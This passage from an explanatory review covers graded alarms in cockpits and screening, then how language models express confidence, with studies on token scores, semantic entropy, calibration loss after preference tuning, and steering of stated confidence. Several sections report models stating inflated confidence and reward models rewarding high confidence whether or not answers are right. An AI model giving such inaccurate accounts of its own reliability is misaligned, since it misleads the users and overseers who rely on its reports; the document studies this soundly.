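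Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that this counts as a test of likelihood alarms, because the levels depended on how close another aircraft would come. Their doubt is reasonable, since the middle level covered the cases that pilots find hardest to judge. The result is still relevant to the many graded warnings in real cockpits and cars that use distance or time in the same way.

### Combining an alarm with one's own judgement

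The people in the chemical plant either had no information except the alarm light or could look up the right answer. Operators often have some other evidence but no way to look up the answer. A radiologist or baggage screener, for example, sees both the image and the computer's assessment of it, and has to combine the two.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether blue or orange was more common in pictures made of dots of both colours. One colour covered about 52% of each picture and the other about 48%. In some blocks of trials, an automated aid showed its judgment first. The aid was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3), and the participants knew this. In the first experiment, it also showed the strength of its evidence, in a message such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". The second experiment left out the number,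 and the third restored it and added points for right answers. Each experiment had about 36 usable participants.

If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best possible combination of their evidence has

joint d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

Participants in the first experiment had a d′ of about 2 on their own and about 2.6 with the aid, but perfect use of the aid would have raised it to about 3.6. They answered about 84% of trials correctly alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 96% with ideal use of the aid and 93% if they had always copied it.

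The aid raised d′ by 0.48 when it gave the strength of its evidence as a number and by 0.55 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The points did not help either, as joint d′ in the third experiment was still about one unit short of ideal. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven possible strategies. The scores were closest to those of someone who defers to the aid in 93% of disagreements, but the way people leaned towards the aid's answers did not fit any of the seven.

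Participants were told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct, so they could not know that 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of the aid's answer, or that 0.30 meant odds of only about 2.5 to 1. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore repeated the task with five ways of showing the aid's strength of evidence: the raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, and words combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar with all of them and remained far below ideal.

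These results are discouraging, but they are weaker evidence against grading than they seem. Going by the shortfalls in the 2017 paper, ideal use of the aid's plain verdicts would have given about 95% right answers, and ideal use of the graded evidence would have added only about one percentage point. People lost far more accuracy by overruling a good aid too often, and labeling its confidence better does not seem to fix that. A graded display could help more with an aid that was right less often and whose confidence ratings distinguished its weak answers from its strong ones.

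The quality of the aid affects how useful it is. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance, but one that was 60% reliable did not. Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) examined how reliability interacts with grading. Students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the system was less confident.

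At 70% and 80% reliability, Zhou found no significant difference between the two alarms. At 90%, the students did worse with the likelihood alarm, and their d′ of 1.87 was well below the 2.56 the system would have achieved alone. With the binary alarm, they did slightly better than the system. Perhaps the less certain warnings encouraged people to overrule a system that was usually right. But there were only six people at each level of reliability, so this finding should be tested in a much larger experiment before anyone designs a checkpoint around it.

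### Confidence displays for pilots and soldiers

The most encouraging result comes from experienced pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The others saw continually updated information about the system's confidence in its own performance.

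The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they had a more accurate idea of how often the system was right. In an earlier study of icing aids with 27 pilots, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, those who received inaccurate advice did worse than those with no aid, especially when the aid told pilots what to do instead of describing the state of the aircraft. A confidence display gives pilots a reason to doubt bad advice before they have followed it for too long.

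McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had time to see whether their response was working, unlike the people judging dots, whose answers were final. When the display showed low confidence and the aircraft handled badly, both signs suggested that the response was wrong, and the pilots could still change it. This difference might explain the pilots' better result, though nobody has tested it directly.

Infantry soldiers have a similar problem telling friend from foe. One combat identification aid uses a device on the rifle to query a transponder on another soldier's helmet. If the transponder replies, the person is a friend. If it doesn't, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's had. Soldiers therefore need to know what share of the people marked "unknown" are hostile.

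*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reviews the research on such displays. In a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants used such an aid to tell friend from foe in a simulation. Knowing the predictive value of the aid's signals improved their trust in it and their reliance on it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared four ways of showing that value, using a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, each either integrated with the identification display or separate from it. People relied on the aid more appropriately and had higher sensitivity (d′) with the mesh and with the integrated display.

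Format mattered for combat identification, unlike in Bartlett and McCarley's study with dots. Placing the likelihood where the person is already looking may help more than changing its units. This is uncertain, because Du and colleagues describe a 2017 study of simulated sonar in which rings around each contact showed how likely it was to be a target, but did not improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

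Du and colleagues tested which measure of a detector's accuracy to show its users. Sixty people steered a group of simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' photographs with the help of an imperfect detector. Those who were given predictive values, or the overall share of correct verdicts, relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who were given its hit and correct rejection rates, probably because most people are bad at calculating a positive predictive value from a hit rate.

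Graded alarms have dependably steered people towards the alerts most likely to be true, at least when the stages had clearly different PPVs and people had practised with them. They did not dependably reduce misses, and a strict binary alarm led to fewer misses in the one direct comparison. They also did not bring people close to ideal use when people had their own evidence to weigh. The pilots who saw the icing aid's changing confidence did benefit, but the study compared them with other pilots, not with an ideal one.

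## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

Token probabilities can be the evidence for a graded alarm, much as gauge readings are. Anyone with access to the probabilities can combine them into a single score for the whole answer.

### Scoring an answer by its wording

If an answer has N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the usual score is

score = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

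Multiplying the token probabilities would give the probability of producing exactly this text, but the product shrinks with every token, which would always make long answers look doubtful. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives a typical probability per token. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the same correction for length in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and concede that it has little theoretical justification but has had some success in practice.

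Suppose someone asks a model who the first president of the United States was. The model gives "George" a probability of 0.50 as the first token and "Washington" 0.45. If the first token is "George", it gives "Washington" a probability of 0.98 as the second.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Chance of this exact text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "George Washington" | 0.50, 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

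Both answers are right, and together they have 94% of the probability. But a reader who sees "Washington" with a score of 0.45 would conclude that the answer is more likely wrong than right.

The averaging can also hide real doubt. If a ten-token sentence has nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.30, its score is 0.88, although the name is the only part that could be wrong.

When a model has many acceptable ways to continue a text, its probability is split among them, so each one can get a low probability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) proposes a correction that raises a token's odds by more in such cases. In its example, a small model gives the same word a probability of 0.0055 after "is not" and 0.00003 after "is". Both look negligible, but the first is about 170 times the second.

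A model's own wrong answers also tend to use wording to which it assigns high probability. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, computed the scores that three small models gave to the correct answers to trivia questions and to their own wrong answers. In most conditions, the wrong answers scored higher. When Cacioli replaced them with wrong answers picked at random, the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones well, with a d′ of 1.7 to 3.4. The score therefore reflects truth to some extent, but it is also higher for familiar phrasing. The size of the effect is uncertain because the automatic marking missed about 30% of right answers, so some of the "wrong" answers were right.

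### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of wording with a prompt that repeats the question, adds a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True). Since "(A)" is a fixed label, paraphrases can't split its probability. Unlike stated confidence, P(True) comes from the model's output probabilities rather than from a number the model writes.

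Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Adding 20 examples with marked answers made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also improved its judgements of short answers, but helped less with computer code and mathematical reasoning.

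Kadavath and colleagues suspected that models would be overconfident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this on six open models by placing the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of a conversation. When the answer was in the model's part, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average and the calibration error was about 10 points higher. So P(True) depends partly on who appears to have given the answer, which doesn't affect whether it is right.

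### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with paraphrases by sampling ten answers to each question. They then grouped the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged this. Finally, they added up the probabilities within each group and computed the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

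semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

If the token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(group). Suppose that ten answers about the capital of Australia split into seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would get 2.30 even though seven of them named the same city.

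Entropy is not a probability, and it can rank questions differently from sample agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. An even split between two cities has an entropy of 0.69, which suggests less uncertainty than the 0.80 in the Canberra example. But its sample agreement is also lower, at 50% compared with 70% for Canberra, which suggests more uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method on six open models with five question sets. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. Semantic entropy works best on errors that change from one sample to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

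The grouping step also makes mistakes. For a question about when a television service was launched, it put answers with the full date and answers with only the year in different groups, and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

### Calibration before and after preference tuning

Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but only when the options were visible and lettered, so that each answer was a single label. A version of the models tuned on human preferences was badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite, showed that tuning also harmed calibration in that commercial model.

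Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of the 2022 models on three different tests by raising the temperature to 2.5 each time. This means dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, converting the results back to probabilities, and rescaling them to add up to 1. With two options, this turns 99% into 86% and leaves 50% unchanged.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the expected calibration error for each base model and for its tuned version in the usual chat format.

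| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Error of option probabilities, base → tuned | Error of P(True), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.65 |
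| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.32 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The calibration error of the option probabilities rose by an average of 16 points, and the chat format accounted for only about 3 of them. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time, so giving nearly 100% to its chosen option on every question would produce an error of about 0.42.

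Tuning usually combines training on example conversations with training on preferences, so these figures don't show which of the two harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the one tuned only on examples were fairly well calibrated, but the one also tuned on preferences was not.

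They also offer an explanation. Suppose a base model's leading answer is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree on it. The model could then predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from its leading answers on such questions. Long training should already have removed such an easily corrected error. Preference tuning rewards the answers people like instead of accurate prediction, so it doesn't push the model toward calibration in this way.

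The argument works only if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a hard mathematics problem that the model works through step by step. The theory therefore predicts that sample agreement will be well calibrated in base models that answer directly, but that preference tuning or step-by-step reasoning can disrupt this calibration.

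Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest. Many tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others. People mostly use tuned models, and many of these now reason before they answer. Agreement among their samples therefore needs checking against real outcomes before anyone treats it as a probability.

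Tuning also makes models worse at producing varied samples on request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far a model's samples were from a distribution it had been asked to follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 before tuning, 0.32 after training on examples, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after training with rewards for correct answers. This suggests that a tuned model's samples may agree partly because tuning has narrowed its output, although the test did not measure factual accuracy.

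### Token scores as a detector of errors

Recalibration can correct token scores only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested whether they do by using the token score to detect the model's own errors. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures.

The next table compares the results on trivia questions with those for the alarms from earlier sections. The version of d′ used for the language models allows the two bell curves to have different spreads. For the alarms, the AUROC is calculated from d′.

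| Detector | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score, Gemma 2 9B (tuned) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Weaker quality-control alarm | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Token score, Mistral 7B (tuned) | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Cockpit conflict alert | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Token score, Llama 3 8B (tuned) | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Token score, Llama 3 8B (base) | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Chemical plant detector | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| Better quality-control alarm | 2.60 | 0.97 |

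As detectors, the token scores of these small models are about as good as the mediocre alarms in the experiments on operators, which is good enough to be useful. The tuned Llama model was right on 83% of the higher-scoring half of its answers, compared with 58% of all its answers. The base and tuned Llama models had nearly the same AUROC, so in this one pair tuning did little harm to how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores were least informative on science and technology questions in all four models.

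These figures depend on correctly identifying which answers were right. The study's first two versions used a program that often rejected a correct answer when it appeared inside a longer sentence. Correcting this raised the models' measured accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points and lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. An earlier finding, that less accurate models had more informative scores, no longer held. Even after the correction, a human check found that about 18% of the answers the program rejected were right.

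Some studies also use meta-d′, which psychologists developed for people who choose between two options and then rate their confidence. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in the original task to produce ratings as informative as those observed. Dividing it by the actual d′ shows how much of the available evidence the ratings use, and a ratio of 1 means they use all of it. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used stated ratings rather than token scores and found ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5 and two other large models on two-choice tasks.

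For token scores, the meta-d′ figures are much less reliable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) put 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects to the tuned Llama 3 8B, running the model at two levels of numerical precision. Meta-d′ ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. Arts questions had the best ratio of the four subjects at the higher precision (1.54) and the worst at the lower precision (0.61). AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, and the order of the subjects was the same at both levels.

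Cacioli has since stopped using meta-d′ for open-ended questions, because they involve no choice between two options from which to calculate a separate d′. That seems right. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still repeats Cacioli's earlier claim that AUROC and the meta-d′ ratio rank models in opposite orders. But in the revised study, the measure that replaced the ratio ranks the models in the same order as AUROC. The AUROC figures do vary, and the same Llama model reached 0.83 in that study.

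### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among sampled answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and separated errors repeated in all 15 from errors that varied. The table gives each method's AUROC range across four open models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
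|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best method to the worst because a repeated error has an entropy at or near zero, the lowest possible value. Some correct answers vary a little, so they look more doubtful than the error.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. A second model can help, because models seldom share repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5 14B. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the answering model's internal activity, and adding a second model's activity raised its AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86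 to 0.81–0.93. But this requires labelled answers and access to the internal activity of both models.

Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing their meanings takes more. Ten samples still give only a rough estimate. If seven of ten agree, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate of agreement runs from about 40% to 89%. If 35 of 50 agree, it runs from about 56% to 81%.

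A token score takes almost no extra computation, but some providers don't release the probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4 when they ran their experiments, although OpenAI later made them available. They used the count-based version of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. Without token probabilities, a user can generate several answers, which takes more computation, or ask the model how sure it is.

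## How a language model comes to state a confidence

A user can ask a model for its confidence in an ordinary prompt, and the request can take several forms. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, first asked for only the answer, then used a second prompt to ask for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for the answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 together. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to solve a problem, without letting them solve it. A rating given before the answer can only be a forecast based on the question, whereas a later rating can take the answer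 into account.

Models seldom express confidence unless asked. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models available in 2023 plain multiple-choice questions, and only about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt.

### From the request to the number

A language model states its confidence by continuing a text that contains the question, the answer and the request for a confidence, and that might end in "Confidence:". Suppose the model gives "95" a probability of 0.5 as the next token, "90" 0.3 and "80" 0.2. If the program that picks tokens chooses "90", the user sees 90%. The 0.3 is the probability of writing "90" at this point, not the probability that the answer is right. If the request allows words, the model produces a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" in the same way.

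Unlike a likelihood alarm, which uses a fixed rule to turn its evidence into a stage, a language model has no fixed rule for stating its confidence, and anything in the prompt can affect the number it gives. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, praise and even irrelevant text placed before the question all raised stated confidence. Telling the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly improve the match between those probabilities and its stated confidence.

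### A confidence stored just after the answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. In open models, researchers can read these activations and edit them to see how the output changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this to test whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when asked. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and a request to choose a confidence category, ending in a colon. The request comes after the line break, so it cannot affect the activation there. If that activation affects the stated confidence, the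 model must have formed some estimate before it read the request.

The researchers added a pattern typical of high or low confidence to the activation at the line break, and the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. This worked best in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it worked best in layers 30 to 35, and at the token just after the line break it had no effect. They also copied the line-break activation from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The second question's stated confidence fell, although the question and its answer were unchanged.

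Using a short prompt that asked for a digit, the researchers stopped the colon from drawing on chosen earlier tokens. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did, while blocking its access to the line break changed the rating in about 21%. Blocking access to the line break made no difference with the longer prompt, perhaps because the information could also reach the colon through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering.

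Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stored information is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was worse at detecting errors than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

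### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and counted the share of right answers. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict this share from the model's activation before it starts to answer. Another probe predicted stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share of right answers.

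Each probe defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions shows how similar they are. The cosine is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Groups of ten directions for each quantity were also nearly as far apart as random groups.

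Two quantities can be correlated even when their directions are at right angles. Height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to be heavier. The small cosine shows that the model does not use one internal scale for both accuracy and stated confidence, but the two could still rise and fall together across questions.

Miao and Ungar also compared the average activations for high and low values of each quantity. By this method, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. They suggest that reasoning interferes with the rating. This is doubtful because the prompt asks for the rating before the model has written any reasoning.

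They then steered the model's stated confidence on each question to match the accuracy probe's estimate of the chance of a right answer. They used a curve measured beforehand to find how much steering produces that confidence on average, and added that amount of the stated-confidence direction to the activations while the model wrote its rating. This reduced the calibration error in all three models, as the table below shows.

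The result shows that the direction controls the number the model states, and that the activations contain a usable estimate of accuracy. But that estimate comes from a probe fitted to labelled answers, and a program could print it without the model stating anything.

### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the model components that raise stated confidence when the answer is wrong. They used tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones, as if the model had given them, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They selected the cases where this made high ratings much less likely and traced the change to particular components.

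A small circuit, a set of connected components, caused most of the effect. Removing 3,000 of the more than half a million connections between components in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high ratings over low ones. The main components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

The circuit does not seem to detect whether an answer is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". On average, replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high ratings about as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", or an unrelated one, such as "board game". The circuit therefore appears to favour whatever answer the model gave. This fits the earlier finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that P(True)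 is higher when an answer appears in the model's part of the conversation. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components in those cases were entirely different. Stated confidence may thus combine a push towards high numbers with some response to truth.

Zhao and colleagues then weakened the ten main components while the model wrote its rating. The table shows their results at the best steering strength they tried, alongside Miao and Ungar's results.

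| Steering by | Model | Questions | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| | Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.360 | 0.107 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Factual (PopQA) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | Factual (PopQA) | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.281 | 0.188 |
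| | Llama 3.2 3B | 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.171 | 0.074 |

Miao and Ungar chose a different amount of steering for each question, whereas Zhao and colleagues applied the same amount to all of them. Lowering every rating reduces an overconfident model's calibration error even if the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Zhao and colleagues did not measure AUROC, so their figures don't show whether this separation improved.

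### Imitation or a distorted report

Researchers disagree about what a stated confidence represents. Some think it imitates how people talk. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model learns from its training text how people sound sure, but not how accurate those people are. (Their company is developing an alternative to language models for quantitative work.) Others think stated confidence reflects real information inside the model but distorts it.

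When language models state a confidence, they seem to imitate their training text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that the numbers are usually multiples of five between 80% and 100%, a pattern also found in the text that such models learn from. Xia and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in three OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and rating. They then estimated each document's influence on the stated confidence by comparing how training on the document would change the model with how training on the rating would change it.

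In OLMo2 13B, documents about confidence usually had more influence than documents about the question, which had the greater influence in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which they had less. That ratio was 1.42 in OLMo2 7B and 1.16 in the older OLMo 7B, so only one of the three models clearly fits the imitation view. The ratios hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could mean that the method mostly measures influence on how the model processes the request, not on the number it gives.

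A model's stated confidence may be a distorted report of what its activations contain. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave nearly the maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while probes of its activations reached 0.62 to 0.84. Cacioli calls this gap and the findings of the three studies of model internals above a "readout failure".

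That description assumes that the model uses the internal information when it states a confidence. A model that only imitated people could contain the same information without using it, so Cacioli's probes and the right angle found by Miao and Ungar fit both views. The swaps by Kumaran and colleagues are stronger evidence for a distorted report, because they changed the stated confidence by changing something the model had computed before it was asked for one. The swaps still don't rule out imitation. People sound surer about well-known facts, which models also tend to get right, so the stored information could partly reflect how sure a person would sound.

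Both views can be partly true. A model could learn its range of numbers from human text and still state higher ones when its internal estimate is higher. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that some of the internal information doesn't reach the output. Across 30 models and eight classification tasks, the correlation within each setting between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer averaged only 0.135. If internal confidences of 60% and 95% both come out as "9 out of 10", recalibration cannot separate them.

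### Why stated confidence is too high

Training on human text is one likely cause of inflated confidence. If people who give a percentage mostly give a high one, a model trained to predict their text will do the same. Preference tuning probably adds to this. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the language model to produce answers it scores highly. Zhou and colleagues identified tuning on human feedback as an important contributor to overconfidence, and found that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Tuning on such ratings therefore discourages the model from expressing doubt, but doesn't necessarily encourage it to claim certainty explicitly.

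Reward models favour answers that state a high numerical confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to identical answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high scores, even for answers that people had rejected. If a 9 is rewarded more than a 2 whether or not the answer is right, tuning will push the model towards stating 9 on every question. Training data for reward models seldom includes confidence scores, so this bias may come from people's reactions to a confident tone.

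Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference tuning, and found that the tuned versions used a narrower range of scores, mostly near the top. A reward model retrained to favour low confidence on rejected answers reduced the calibration error, which supports the idea that the reward was a cause. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B stayed well calibrated after training on example answers, but that preference tuning on the same data made its calibration worse. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model correctly flagged 67.8% of its own errors before preference tuning and about 45% afterwards.

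But preference tuning cannot be the only cause, because Zhang and colleagues found that small base models, which have had no such tuning, also often gave scores of 8 or 10. The direction that controls stated confidence also exists before tuning. Miao and Ungar took it from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used it to lower the tuned version's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%.

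## How accurate and how stable stated confidence is

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that the confidence stated by models tuned on human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Researchers have since relied on stated confidence for commercial models.

A more recent comparison, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), weakly supports the same conclusion. It found stated confidence and token probabilities about equally well calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with stated confidence often slightly better. But the models reasoned before answering, which makes their token probabilities hard to interpret. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give C a probability near 1 whether or not C is right.

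### Fifteen models on ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, the broadest recent test of stated confidence. Its July 2026 results cover 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested on 200 multiple-choice questions. The questions fall into four groups of 50. The first group requires the model to picture what happens to moving objects, such as a marble in an upturned mug. The second requires exact arithmetic, and the third requires a particular word from a well-known book. Questions in the last group are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

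Each question has four options. Each model had to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and was told that 25 means a random guess. Every model answered the whole set three times. One volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence every time scores 0.1875. The table gives the results for seven of the models and the volunteer. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows what each would have scored by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, as the forecaster Flat did in the earlier example.

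| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of a flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

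Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score. Gemini was right more often, but its confidence improved on a flat forecast by only 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Claude's and 0.103 for the volunteer's.

Part of that improvement is easy to get on such a mixed set of questions. The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions, 88% of the arithmetic, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Stating only the percentage for each question's category as the confidence would have lowered the score from 0.208 to 0.157, about half of the way to 0.105. Stated confidence would improve the score less on a set of questions that all looked equally hard.

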